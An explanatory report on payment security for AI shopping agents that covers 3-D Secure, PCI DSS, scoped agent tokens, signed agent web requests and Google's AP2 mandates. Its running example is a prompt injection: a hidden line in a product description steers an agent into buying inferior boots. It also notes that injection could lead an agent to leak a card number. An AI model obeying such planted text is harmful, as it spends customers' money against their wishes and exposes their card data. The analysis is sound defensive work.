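Visa's required sentence doesn't include the product, and dynamic linking covers only the amount and the payee. If a shop sells two pairs of boots at $140, the customer could see the same approval screen for either pair. If a hidden line in a product description leads the agent to choose the poor pair, the customer can carefully check the merchant and the amount in the bank's app and still approve the purchase. On a large marketplace, the payee may be the marketplace itself, so the screen might not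 show a change of seller either.

This omission was reasonable when people did their own shopping. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) notes that a person who clicks "Buy" on a trusted interface implicitly provides both authentication and intent. When an agent chooses the item, the issuer can correctly authenticate the customer and still not know whether the customer wanted these boots.

The liability shift could make matters worse by moving a loss that the seller caused to the issuer. Suppose the seller of the poor boots wrote the hidden line, the payment passed 3DS, and the customer reported it as fraud. The seller could dispute the chargeback by pointing to the successful authentication. The customer may have other grounds for a chargeback, such as goods that don't match their description, and the liability shift doesn't protect the seller from those. It also doesn't settle who is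 legally liable for an agent's wrong purchase.

Issuers could add the item to the approval screen, but customers would lose some privacy. Murdoch and Anderson complained in 2010 that 3DS gave banks and their contractors more detail about purchases than earlier payment systems had.

### Absent customers before AI agents

Customers were absent from many card payments long before AI agents. In a merchant-initiated payment, such as a monthly phone bill, the merchant starts the charge under an earlier agreement. Merchants also often store card details so that customers don't have to retype them, but in these card-on-file purchases the customer may still be present and click "Buy".

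3DS supports these payments through requestor-initiated (3RI) messages. Arcot, an authentication vendor, defines them in *EMV 3DS Recommendations 1H2024* (2024) as requests that the merchant's side generates without cardholder activity. The cardholder is present when the agreement begins. According to EMVCo's white paper, the first successful authentication produces transaction identifiers, and the merchant should include one or both in later requests so that the issuer can look up the original. The messages can also specify a fixed or variable amount, the minimum number of days between payments, an expiry date, and the maximum number of instalments. According to Visa Acceptance Solutions, the merchant can obtain a new authentication value for each later payment without the cardholder present.

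Merchants can use 3RI authentication for more than subscriptions. HyperPay's *3DS Requestor Initiated (3RI) authentication*, a processor's guide, includes charges whose final amount was unknown at the start, such as damage to a rental car or a late hotel checkout. It also includes renewing an authentication, because a merchant that seeks authorisation more than 90 days after the first authentication needs a new authentication value to keep its liability protection. CardinalCommerce's *Merchant Initiated (3RI) Conditional Lookup Fields* lists delayed shipments, top-ups, and mail and telephone orders.

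The closest precedent for a shopping agent is probably an example in PayPal's *Merchant Initiated Authentication (3RI)*. A customer books a trip through a travel agent and authenticates at checkout. Later the travel agent requests a separate authentication value for a $1,000 airline ticket, and the airline uses that value to charge the card. The airline can therefore rely on an authentication that another company obtained.

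*Agentic checkout beyond the hype*, an article by the consultancy Reply, suggests extending this pattern to AI agents through merchant-initiated payments with explicit consent limited to the agent. This could work well for repeat orders. For example, a customer could authenticate an agreement with one coffee roaster, set a monthly limit, and let the agent decide when to reorder.

The boot purchase is a harder case than PayPal's example, where the customer had booked the trip before the airline charged for it, because the agent picks the shop and the item after the customer has given permission. If the customer has never bought from that shop, the shop has no earlier authentication to cite, and HyperPay's guide requires one. The agent provider could take the travel agent's role and authenticate the customer in advance, but the customer would be approving something like "boots in my size from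 any shop, under $150".

The EU's exemptions fit such a permission poorly. The recurring-payment exemption requires the same amount and payee each time, and the trusted-payee exemption requires the customer to have listed the payee beforehand. Dynamic linking allows a single code for a batch of payments, but the customer has to approve the total and the specific payees. Calling the purchase merchant-initiated might avoid some of these conditions, though that label seems wrong for an order that the agent started. The law firm Ashurst expects strong authentication to apply when an agent initiates a payment and when it sets up a mandate for merchant-initiated payments.

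A bad purchase by a shopping agent is also harder to spot than a wrong recurring charge. A gym that normally charges $40 a month has little discretion, and a $400 charge stands out. With a shopping agent, a new product from a new shop may be what the customer asked for, so neither the issuer nor the customer has an obvious baseline for comparison.

### Proposals to authenticate the customer earlier

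EMVCo has not yet changed 3DS for agents. Manahan (2026) reported in *Agentic payments and digital payment credentials* that EMVCo's new task force would evaluate how 3DS can best support agentic payments. The draft framework EMVCo (2026) released on 1 September concentrates on recording what the customer authorised.

The legal position is also unsettled. Freshfields found that none of the current UK or EU rules explicitly address authentication that a non-human initiates. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* asks whether a bank would be checking the consumer's identity or "the agent's delegated authority". The British government is considering changes to its rules. In a separate briefing, Freshfields identified authentication standards as one of two particular areas of focus in the government's 2026 consultation.

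The main proposal is to authenticate the customer when they give the agent permission. *The Agentic Commerce Trust Gap*, by Outseer, which sells 3DS software to issuers, recommends a strong check at that moment, followed by monitoring of the agent's behaviour and a new challenge to the customer if the risk increases. Freshfields similarly suggests giving the agent a token, limited in time and scope, as evidence that the customer was authenticated earlier.

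An early check doesn't require the customer to be awake when the agent buys, and it can be very secure, for example if the customer uses a fingerprint in the bank's app. But the customer may have only limits to approve, with no merchant or price yet, so the check can't replace dynamic linking for a purchase that the agent has yet to find. The later challenge could supply the merchant and the amount, but the issuer has little reason to send one for an injected purchase that stays within the limits, goes to an ordinary shop and costs a normal amount.

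## What PCI DSS protects

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), from the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), is meant to stop thieves from copying card numbers out of a shop's database, which 3-D Secure doesn't do. An AI agent that handles a card number creates new places for the number to leak, and it's often unclear whether anyone has to protect them.

### Account data and the systems around it

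PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), version 4.0.1, divides account data into two groups. Cardholder data is the card number (PAN), plus the cardholder's name, the expiry date and the service code when they accompany it. Sensitive authentication data is the security code printed on the card, the PIN, and the full contents of the magnetic stripe or their equivalent on the chip.

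A merchant may store card numbers if it keeps storage to a minimum and makes the numbers unreadable, for example by encrypting them. Once the issuer has authorised the payment, the merchant may not keep the security code or the PIN, even in encrypted form.

The cardholder data environment consists of the systems, people and processes that store, process or transmit account data, plus any system with unrestricted access to those systems. PCI DSS also covers systems that could affect the data's security without handling it, such as a web server that sends shoppers to a payment page. Suppose the boot shop keeps card numbers in one database and product photos on another server. If the photo server can connect freely to the database, PCI DSS applies to it too. The shop can take the photo server out of scope by isolating it so well that a break-in there couldn't endanger the card data.

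PCI DSS covers stored card data in any format. PCI SSC lists paper, audio, images and video among the forms of storage, so a screenshot of a completed checkout form is covered if it shows the card number.

### Database thieves, insiders and skimmers

The storage rules protect against a thief who breaks into a merchant's database. Encryption makes the stolen card numbers useless without the key, and the ban on keeping security codes means the thief can't steal the codes that many online shops ask for. Encryption in transit protects against someone who intercepts the data on an open network.

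Other rules limit what insiders, and outsiders with stolen passwords, can do. Companies must give people access only to the data their jobs require, identify each user, and log all access to card data. Open Security Architecture's list of the clauses, *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard v4.0.1*, includes restrictions on displaying full card numbers and copying cardholder data. According to SecurityMetrics' *A Guide to New Requirements in PCI DSS 4.0.1*, companies have also had to require multi-factor authentication since March 2025 for all non-console access to the cardholder data environment, meaning access over a network instead of at the machine itself.

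Encrypting the database doesn't help if a thief copies the card number while the customer is typing it. Criminals do this by planting a script on the payment page, which is called e-skimming. *Your Journey Through Key New PCI DSS v4.x Requirements* (Young, 2024) describes two controls that PCI SSC introduced in response: an inventory that justifies every script on the page, and alerts when the scripts or certain page headers change. Not every merchant has to report on them. In January 2025, PCI SSC removed both from SAQ A, a short self-assessment form for merchants that outsource their card handling, and added other conditions for using the form (Bloomfield, 2025, *Latest Insights from the PCI Security Standards Council*).

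These controls would do little against the hidden line in the boot seller's product description, because the line is plain text rather than a script and sits on a product page, which the shopper sees before the payment page.

### Following a card number through a browser agent

Suppose the customer asks an agent with a hosted browser to buy the $140 boots. If the shop has the customer's card on file, the checkout page will normally show only the last four digits, and the agent can pay without receiving the full number. But if the customer types the full number into the chat, or the browser autofills it, it can end up in several other places.

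The page text or screenshot that an agent's software captures can contain the card number. The merchant must protect its own checkout page and servers, but it doesn't control what the customer's software copies. If the browser is hosted, the copy sits on the agent provider's servers. By PCI SSC's definition, a company that stores, processes or transmits card numbers has a cardholder data environment, but the definition doesn't determine whether anyone will make the provider comply. If the browser runs on the customer's laptop, the customer is unlikely to have any PCI duties there, but the software may still send the screenshot to a model that runs elsewhere.

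The software then places the page in the model's context window, the text and images that the model receives when it chooses its next action. Agents often resend earlier steps with each new one. If the card number first appears at step 20 of a 30-step purchase, the model may receive it ten more times. If the model's provider is subject to PCI DSS, the rules on processing and transmission would apply to it. Encrypting stored data offers little protection because the model receives the number unencrypted, and a prompt injection could cause it to type the number into a form on another site.

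When the agent fills in the checkout form, the model's instruction to the software (a tool call) contains the card number. Encryption in transit protects the number on its way to the shop. The provider could keep the number out of the model by having the model write a placeholder, which ordinary software replaces with the real number when it fills in the form. That software would still handle card data, and the number could return to the model in the next screenshot unless the software masks the field.

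The provider needs detailed logs to find out why an agent made a purchase, but a complete log may contain the card number and the security code. If the provider is subject to PCI DSS, it has to make the number unreadable in the log and remove the code once the issuer has authorised the payment. Software can search text for strings of digits that look like card numbers, but finding them reliably in thousands of screenshots is harder.

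The same storage rules would cover the agent's long-term memory, where it keeps facts for later conversations. If a customer wants the agent to remember a card, the provider could store the number in an encrypted vault outside the model's memory, but it couldn't keep the security code for the next purchase. The model might instead write both into an ordinary text note because they seem useful, and poor separation between users could then expose them to another customer.

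The last place is the model supplier, if the agent provider rents its model from another company. Revilla, in *PCI DSS and the AI Agent Era*, argues that the agent provider should then treat the supplier as a third-party service provider, because the supplier receives the prompts. If the standard applies to the agent provider, it would have to vet the supplier, have a suitable agreement with it, and check its compliance status at least once a year. The agent provider can meet this requirement even if the supplier doesn't comply with PCI DSS. According to PCI SSC, a company that only passes on encrypted data, without access to the keys, may have no PCI duties for that data. This exception is little use to a model supplier, because its model has to read the text.

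### An agent provider that works for the cardholder

It's unsettled whether a shopping agent's provider has to follow PCI DSS. PCI SSC intends the standard for all entities that store, process or transmit account data, which seems to include a provider with card numbers on its servers. But PCI SSC leaves the decision about who must comply to the organisations that run compliance programmes, such as the card networks and acquirers. They can put pressure on a merchant through its acquirer, but an agent provider may have no contract with any of them.

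The rules for service providers also fit agent purchases poorly. PCI SSC uses "customer" to mean the business that hires a service provider, such as a merchant that pays a company to store its card data. The merchant must oversee that company. A shopper who uses an agent isn't a business with a compliance programme, and the boot shop may not know that an agent placed the order.

An AI agent probably isn't a cardholder under PCI DSS, because it isn't an individual. PCI SSC's *PCI DSS v4.0 Glossary of Terms, Abbreviations, and Acronyms* (2022) defines a cardholder as the customer to whom the card was issued "or any individual authorized to use the payment card", which includes an office assistant with permission to use the company card. A provider that keeps thousands of customers' card numbers on its own servers would also have a weak case for saying that it merely acts for the cardholder,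 as a web browser does, because those servers are as attractive to a thief as a merchant's database.

A provider that never meant to collect card numbers may receive them because customers paste them into the chat. Version 4.0.1 added a passage on this situation, according to PCI SSC's *PCI DSS v4.0 to v4.0.1 Summary of Changes*. A company that receives card data through an unintended channel can either secure the channel under PCI DSS or delete the data and take steps to prevent a repeat. For a general chatbot, deleting the data is much more practical than bringing the whole chat service into PCI DSS scope.

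The position is clearer when a bank or merchant has a contract with the provider. A company appears on Mastercard's *SDP Compliant Registered Service Provider List* only if at least one Mastercard customer has registered it and Mastercard has received proof of its PCI assessment. An agent provider that works only for shoppers may have nobody to register it. PCI SSC issued further guidance on service providers on 10 November 2026. The guidance is intended for merchants, service providers, assessors and acquirers (Malone, 2026, *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Understanding PCI DSS Third-Party Service Providers*).

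### What the Council advises about AI

Under the AI principles that PCI SSC published on its blog, AI systems "must" do only one thing, which is comply with any PCI requirements that already apply. The rest is advice, including a suggestion that agents paying on behalf of cardholders use payment tokens or single-use card numbers instead of the real number. A single-use number is worthless to a thief who copies it after the purchase.

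PCI SSC adds that limits on total spending, frequency, merchant and lifetime can reduce the risk further, but it calls these "beyond the scope of PCI requirements". It recommends giving each AI system its own revocable credentials and treating the system as a possible "malicious insider" when planning for incidents. It also says companies should log the prompts and the model's reasoning where possible, and protect the system against prompt injection, including attacks that aim to make fraudulent payments.

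Revilla, who founded the payment software project jPOS, complained that the standard "has nothing to say about any of this". PCI SSC's first AI guidance, from March 2025, covered assessors' use of AI in their own work. Revilla's main objection is that the rules on access and authentication assume that the user is either a person or a conventional service account, while an agent can act across several systems and an attacker can manipulate it through its inputs. *AI and PCI DSS*, by another practitioner on jcmunera.pages.dev, is more optimistic. It concedes that the standard may not mention AI by name, but argues that companies can do a lot with the existing rules, starting with an inventory of their AI tools.

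Revilla's criticism seems right about access control and less so about storage. Access controls mostly check that a user has valid credentials and the right permissions, and an agent hijacked by a prompt injection has both. The ban on keeping security codes applies whether a person or a model recorded the code.

PCI SSC answered part of this criticism in October 2026 with *Security Considerations for AI Systems*. According to *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026), the document recommends "least agency", which means giving a system only the access and capabilities its task requires. It also advises against combining sensitive data, unrestricted input from untrusted sources and outside communication in one AI system. A shopping agent that holds a card number, reads sellers' pages and submits orders combines all three.

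For work that needs all three, the document recommends dividing the job among agents with different permissions. One agent could read the product pages without access to the card, and another could pay without reading the pages. This would make the card number much harder to steal, but the first agent could still choose the poor boots and pass that choice to the second.

The guidance also calls for explicit human approval of actions that involve readable card data. If a provider applied this to the order at three in the morning, an agent with the real card number would have to wait for someone's approval. But the guidance is advisory and the official standard takes precedence, so the provider doesn't have to require that approval (*PCI SSC Publishes Additional Guidance on Securing AI in Payment Environments*, Council press release carried by IT Business Net, 2026).

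The standard may change. PCI SSC's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) invited feedback on version 4.0.1 between 3 June and 20 July, and asked which requirements need attention because of AI and mobile technology. The instructions describe the consultation as a way to decide whether to revise the standard, whereas PCI SSC's accompanying announcement, *Request for Comments PCI Data Security Standard PCI DSS v4.0.1*, describes it as the beginning of the next iteration.

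### A bad purchase with no leak

A revised standard that covered every agent provider would still leave a large gap if it protected only card data. The hidden line can lead the agent to buy the poor boots with the card on file even when the boot shop complies fully with PCI DSS.

This purchase puts the customer's authority to spend at risk, and the agent can use that authority without knowing the card number. A single-use card number wouldn't prevent the $140 loss, because buying the wrong boots would be its one permitted use. A thief who takes over the customer's account with the agent provider doesn't need the card number either, because the agent will pay for whatever the thief orders.

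## Agent tokens and signed agent requests

Card networks and payment processors have added two main safeguards for agent purchases. One is a payment token that works only within set limits, so a thief who copies it can't spend freely. The other is a digital signature on the agent's web requests, which lets a shop check whose agent is visiting. Both work with the existing card system and without the customer present at checkout.

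### From card numbers to agent tokens

When a customer saves a card in a phone wallet or with a large shop, the card network can issue a payment token to replace the card number. The network records which card the token stands for and where it can be used. During a purchase, the merchant sends the token through its acquirer as if it were a card number, usually with a cryptogram. The network checks the cryptogram and the restrictions, looks up the real card number, and asks the issuer to authorise the payment. A thief who steals a token restricted to one shop can't use it at another.

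Agent tokens add the agent to these restrictions. Mastercard calls its version agentic tokens and offers them through Agent Pay, its programme for AI purchases. Visa's equivalent is part of Visa Intelligent Commerce, which Digital Transactions describes as an initiative to let AI agents shop online for consumers. According to PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar*, Visa wants to link an authenticated customer to the agent, the credential it pays with and the limits of its authority.

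A network can enforce only the limits it has the data to check. An authorisation request contains the merchant, the amount, the currency and the time, but normally not the product. The network can therefore enforce "this shop, up to $150, before Friday" but not "waterproof boots in size 9".

### Redeeming a Shared Payment Token

The payment processor Stripe wrote the Agentic Commerce Protocol with OpenAI, and the protocol's checkout messages can carry a Stripe token from the agent to the shop. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes this token, called a Shared Payment Token, as a limited reference that points to a payment method in the agent's Stripe account without ever revealing the card number. Stripe uses "agent" to mean the application that holds the account. The language model inside that application may or may not choose the token's limits.

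Suppose the agent has found the boots for $140. The provider's software asks Stripe for a token, identifying the customer's stored card in `payment_method` and the boot shop in `seller_details`. An optional `external_id` in `seller_details` can narrow the token to one seller on a platform or to one basket. Under `usage_limits`, the software sets `currency` to US dollars, `max_amount` to 14000 (in cents) and `expires_at` to the token's expiry time. The sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* has a $10 limit and expires 24 hours after creation.

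Stripe returns an identifier, a `status` of "active" and an `amount_captured` of zero. The provider passes the identifier to the shop, which can look up the limits and the card's brand, expiry date and last four digits, as Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* shows. The shop may also see risk scores, including one for the likelihood that a bot is using the credential. That score is hard to interpret here because a shopping agent is a bot, so a shop that blocks high scores could turn away honest customers.

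To take the money, the shop creates a PaymentIntent, Stripe's record of a payment, and confirms it with the token. Stripe copies the payment method for the shop, without the result of any earlier security-code check, and processes the payment. It then notifies both the shop and the provider. If the shop tries to take $240, or waits until the token has expired, Stripe rejects the payment. Lago, which makes billing software, relies on Stripe for these checks and doesn't validate the token in advance. The provider can revoke an unused token.

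In Stripe's guide, the agent sets the maximum to match the order total. This stops the shop from charging more than the agreed price, but by then the agent has already chosen the shop and the boots. A limit that the customer sets beforehand and the model can't change is more useful against manipulation, because the attacker has to stay within it.

### How much a thief can take

Suppose a thief copies the number of a card with a $5,000 credit limit and no balance. If nobody notices, the thief can spend $5,000 at any shops that accept the number. If the thief instead steals a token limited to $150 at one merchant, the loss can't exceed $150, and the thief has to find a way to profit from a payment to that merchant.

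This limit applies to each token, so an attacker who controls the agent may be able to request more of them:

maximum loss = the smaller of (number of tokens × $150) and the available credit

The attacker can spend $4,950 with 33 tokens, and the 34th reaches the credit limit. To prevent this, the provider or the network has to keep a running total of spending across all the tokens.

A limit that resets also weakens the bound on total spending. An alpha version of Stripe's code library includes a recurring interval after which the token's amount limit resets. A token with a $150 monthly limit that lasts a year would allow $1,800 of spending.

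A lower maximum loss can come with a higher expected loss. In an invented example, a thief has a 0.1% chance of draining the $5,000 card this year, for an expected loss of $5, and a manipulated agent has a 5% chance of wasting the whole $150, for an expected loss of $7.50. The token is still much safer than the card number against theft, but customers who feel safe because of it may let agents buy unattended far more often, which could cancel some of the benefit.

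### Signing a web request

An agent token matters only at checkout. Many shops block bots, so the shop must first decide whether to allow the agent onto its site. An agent can put its name in the request's user-agent field, but anyone can copy that name. IP addresses don't reliably identify an agent either, because many companies rent servers from the same cloud providers.

*HTTP Message Signatures*, by Backman, Richer and Sporny, defines a way to sign selected parts of a web request. The IETF, an internet standards body, published it as RFC 9421 in February 2024. Web Bot Auth applies this method to bots and agents, and *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out its current draft. The agent provider creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one, and publishes the public one at a web address it controls. The provider's software signs each request with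 the private key, and the shop checks the signature with the public key.

Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, print an example of a request from an agent that is browsing a shop for a Visa cardholder. It contains these fields:

| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `@authority` | The shop's domain name | Ties the signature to one shop |
| `@path` | The location of one page | Ties it to that page |
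| `created` and `expires` | Two times, one hour apart | Set the period of validity |
| `keyid` | A code for a public key | Shows which key to check against |
| `alg` | Ed25519 | Names the signature method |
| `nonce` | A random value | Allows the checker to reject a second use |
| `tag` | web-bot-auth | Gives the purpose of the signature |
| `Signature` | A long code | Proves that someone with the private key signed the fields |

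Cloudflare, where Lohe and Allen work, handles web traffic for many shops and can check these requests for them. It finds the public key, checks that the request is still within its one-hour validity period, and confirms that it hasn't recently seen the nonce. It then checks the tag, rebuilds the signed text from the request, and verifies the signature. Signature verification fails if someone has redirected the request to another shop or page.

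The standards are not yet fully compatible. Lohe and Allen say the tag should be "agent-browser-auth" for browsing and "agent-payer-auth" for paying, so their own example would fail their check. Meunier and Major require "web-bot-auth" and allow shops to discard anything else. They also require a header giving the address of the provider's keys, which Lohe and Allen's example lacks. An agent could satisfy both schemes by attaching two signatures, which the draft allows.

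A more serious gap for purchases is that none of the fields in the example covers the body of the request, where a checkout form typically puts the boot size, the quantity and the delivery address. Encryption protects the body as it crosses the internet, but a compromised server handling the request for the shop could change the address without invalidating the signature. The provider can prevent this by adding a digest of the body, a short code that changes if the content does, and signing that too. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most bots, unlike an agent that places orders, only fetch pages.

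The nonce is also optional in the general draft, although Visa and Mastercard require it. In June, Meunier and Major recommended that agents include one, but their September version adds no nonce requirements to those in RFC 9421. Without a nonce, anyone who sees a signature that covers only the domain can reuse it for any page or order at the same shop until it expires. The draft recommends an expiry of up to 24 hours.

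A shop that stores keys incorrectly can also let an attacker impersonate an agent provider. Suppose an attacker visits a shop under its own name, and the shop saves the attacker's public key. The attacker then signs a second request with the same key but gives the web address of a well-known agent provider. If the shop looks up keys only by their identifying code, it finds the saved key, accepts the signature, and attributes the request to the provider. The provider can't detect the impersonation, because the shop never contacts it. Meunier and Major therefore require shops to store each key together with the address it came from.

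The draft offers no way to revoke a provider's stolen private key immediately. The provider can remove the public key from its directory, but shops may continue to use a saved copy, which they can keep for a day in the draft's example.

### What Visa adds to the signature

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on Web Bot Auth. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that an approved agent tells the shop whether it means to browse or buy and whether the consumer already has an account there, and can also send payment data. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare, checks the agent's signature against Visa's registry of approved agents.

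Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) claims that a merchant can verify that the agent is legitimate and "has the user's permission to act". According to Meunier and Major, however, verifying the underlying signature proves only that someone with a key published at a certain address signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request.

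A shop that accepts Visa's claim relies on Visa to have vetted the provider, and on the provider to have obtained the customer's permission. This may be reasonable, since shops already rely on card networks and banks in many ways. But the signature can't prove that a particular customer wanted a particular pair of boots, so the shop should treat the claim of permission as the provider's word.

Under the June draft, a signing key also must not be tied to an individual person. The provider would therefore sign for many customers with the same key, and its signature would look the same if a thief had taken over one of their accounts. Visa's protocol can supply more information about the consumer, such as an email address, a loyalty number or a reference to a card on file. These help the shop recognise an account, but a thief who controls that account would send the same details. Visa's *Getting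 started with Trusted Agent Protocol* mentions further signatures for consumer recognition and payment, which could protect such data from changes in transit.

Suppose the boot purchase uses both a signature and a token, and the hidden line still leads the agent to the poor boots. Both checks pass because the signature correctly identifies the agent and the payment is within the token's limits, but neither check covers why the agent chose those boots.

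The safeguards could make it easier for a manipulated agent to reach the checkout. Cloudflare plans a rule that shops can switch on to let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard bypass their other bot protections. A shop that does this should still monitor what those agents do on its site. The signature also does not protect against fake shops, which can verify an agent as easily as real shops can.

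### Know your agent

Companies now use "know your agent" to describe checks on AI similar to the identity checks that banks have long had to make under "know your customer" rules. Gordon (2026), in *'Know your agent'*, quotes Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, on what a bank would need to ask: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" A bank can largely answer the first two questions with a signature and a registry. To answer the third, it needs a record of the customer's permission, which signed mandates are meant to provide.

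According to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026), the three companies announced in September 2026 that they had begun work on a shared framework that would let card networks, digital wallets, agent platforms and marketplaces recognise trusted agents from one another's systems. Ant International is a payments company in the same group as Bian's firm. Each participant would keep its own approval and risk controls, so an agent that Visa trusts could still fail Mastercard's checks. The companies are working through BuildFin.ai, a platform convened by Singapore's central bank, and building on Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Ant's Agentic Mobile Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Because Verifiable Intent records what the customer authorised, the framework may eventually cover authorisation as well as identity.

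An agent's identity is a weaker guide to its behaviour than a person's or an ordinary program's. According to an April International Monetary Fund note cited by Gordon, AI agents can give different answers to the same prompt, while payment systems depend on predictable rules. Web Bot Auth also identifies the agent by a web address, so a provider can replace the underlying model and keep the same verified identity. A check made when the provider registered would be little help in predicting how the new model handles a hostile product page.

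EMVCo says only that it "may consider" capabilities for know-your-agent checks and for Agentic Transaction Indicators, which would show that a payment involved an agent acting for a consumer. An issuer that received an indicator could apply different fraud rules, for example by not treating a data-centre address as suspicious.

Such an indicator would work only if someone reported that an agent was involved. Most agent orders still go through a browser, and an agent that operates the customer's own browser without signing its requests can look like the customer. Meunier and Major designed their protocol for honest clients that want shops to recognise them. Shops and issuers therefore couldn't assume that a payment without an indicator came from a person.

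### Which products are live

Mastercard's virtual card for agents was the clearest example of a live product in September 2026. In the same week, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reported that Visa and Mastercard had both released products to manage the risks of AI agents. But Sataua noted that Visa itself described Intelligent Commerce as still being deployed.

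Visa has published the Trusted Agent Protocol with sample code, and merchants and independent developers can build on it. The sample includes a demo agent, shop and registry that a developer can run on one computer. The release does not show how many shops use the protocol. Web Bot Auth is still a working draft, although companies such as Cloudflare already support it.

Stripe's guide marks Shared Payment Tokens as a "private preview", so they aren't yet open to every business. Their best-known use was in ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, which OpenAI removed in March 2026. EMARKETER's *Visa debuts agentic payment infrastructure as card rails evolve to maintain dominance* describes Instant Checkout as backed by Stripe and powered by the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Lago's software can also use the tokens to collect payment for invoices.

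## Signed mandates in Google's AP2 and EMVCo's draft Intent Services

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what the customer has authorised, which agent tokens and signed web requests don't. Google announced it on 16 September 2025, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, and released version 0.2 in April 2026. AP2 works inside a commerce protocol such as the Universal Commerce Protocol, which handles the catalogue and the basket. AP2 expresses the customer's permission as a mandate, a signed record that a shop or payment company can check before the sale goes through.

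### Five roles

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work of a purchase among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds the product, fills the basket and carries out the purchase.
- The credential provider, for example a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment and restricts its use.
- The merchant sets the contents and price of the order.
- The merchant payment processor takes the payment for the merchant.
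- The trusted surface shows the customer what they are about to authorise and obtains their consent.

One company can play several roles. For example, an agent provider might run the shopping agent, the trusted surface and the credential provider, which would concentrate a lot of trust in that company.

The specification calls a role "agentic" if a language model handles its messages or does any of its processing. The shopping agent is normally agentic, the trusted surface must not be, and the other three roles may be either. Any check on a mandate, whichever role performs it, must run in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input. A merchant can therefore use a chatbot to sell boots but not to decide whether a mandate is valid.

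### Two mandates and a shared hash

AP2 splits the customer's permission into two mandates so that each company sees mainly what it needs. Each mandate has an open form, which sets limits for a later purchase, and a closed form, which approves a specific purchase.

| | Checkout Mandate | Payment Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks it | The merchant | The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |
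| What the open form can limit | Merchants and items | Amount, payees, payment methods, dates, number of uses and total budget |
| What the closed form approves | One checkout signed by the merchant | One payment, with its payee, amount and payment method |

The merchant's signed checkout links the closed mandates. It lists the items and the total, and software computes a digest of it, called a hash. Both mandates contain this hash under different names:

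checkout_hash = transaction_id = hash(signed checkout)

If a thief steals a Payment Mandate for the $140 boots and attaches it to a $140 order for headphones, the processor must refuse the payment because the hashes don't match.

The hash also protects the customer's privacy, because the credential provider can check the payment without learning that the customer bought boots. The provider could still try to guess the contents by hashing every likely basket and comparing the results. To prevent this, AP2 requires the merchant to use a signature method that adds randomness to the signed checkout.

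### Buying the boots with the customer present

AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out a human-present purchase, which for the boots would go as follows:

1. The customer asks for hiking boots, and the agent fills a basket at the shop.
2. The shop creates a checkout for the boots at $140 and signs it.
3. The agent asks the credential provider which payment methods the customer has, and selects one.
4. The agent drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate and passes them to the trusted surface.
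5. The trusted surface displays them. The customer approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both.
6. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
7. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with the current basket and starts the payment.
8. The payment processor checks that the Payment Mandate belongs to this checkout. The processor and the shop then return signed receipts.

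The issuer can still send a 3-D Secure challenge, which the customer should answer on a trusted surface. According to the specification, a traditional checkout can often replace this whole procedure, since the customer is present to approve the final order.

The protection depends on the trusted surface displaying the order correctly. In a sample wallet request in AP2's documentation, the agent supplies the text for the approval screen in one object and the mandates in another, and both describe the same $150 purchase. But if a wallet displayed the text without comparing it with the mandates, a compromised agent could show the customer one purchase and get a signature for another. The dishonest terminal that showed Alice $20 and requested $2,000 from her card worked the same way. Keeping language models out of the trusted surface doesn't prevent this, because ordinary software can have the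 same flaw.

The security of a mandate also depends on who holds the signing key. In the "User Credential" model, the customer's wallet signs with a credential from an issuer that the merchant trusts. The sample uses a Digital Payment Credential, a type of credential for card payments that EMVCo is also standardising. EMVCo released a draft data format for it in June 2026. In the "Trusted Agent Provider" model, the agent provider obtains the customer's consent and then signs with its own key. The merchant must rely on the provider's claim that the customer approved, and anyone who stole the provider's key could forge mandates for all its customers. The specification requires the provider to keep the key where the agent cannot access it.

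### Buying the boots while the customer sleeps

In a human-not-present purchase, the customer signs open mandates and leaves. Suppose the customer wants a certain model of boots if the price drops to $120 this month. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate that allows one pair of that model from either of two shops. The open Payment Mandate sets a maximum of $120, names the same two shops as payees, and links to the open Checkout Mandate by including its hash. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the matching private key. The trusted surface shows the limits to the customer, who approves them.

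At three in the morning, one shop cuts the price to $118. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs the checkout as before. The agent creates the closed mandates and signs them with its own key. The credential provider receives both the open and closed Payment Mandates and checks that the $118 price and the payee are within the limits before issuing a token. The shop receives both Checkout Mandates and checks the item and the merchant.

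If a shop or credential provider can't tell whether an order meets the limits, it can return an error that brings the customer back to approve the final order. AP2's designers recommend giving open mandates the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish the task. The sample mandate in the documentation lasts an hour, but the boot order needs a month, which gives an attacker much longer to manipulate the agent.

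### What changed from version 0.1

Version 0.1 used different mandates. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* describes a Cart Mandate for human-present purchases, with the exact items and prices, and an Intent Mandate for human-not-present purchases, with limits such as a product category and a budget. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes the Intent Mandate as a free-form goal, such as "buy Nike Pegasus 41 men's size 10". Someone has to interpret such a goal before checking a basket against it. The limits in version 0.2 have defined fields and rules, so ordinary code can check the basket.

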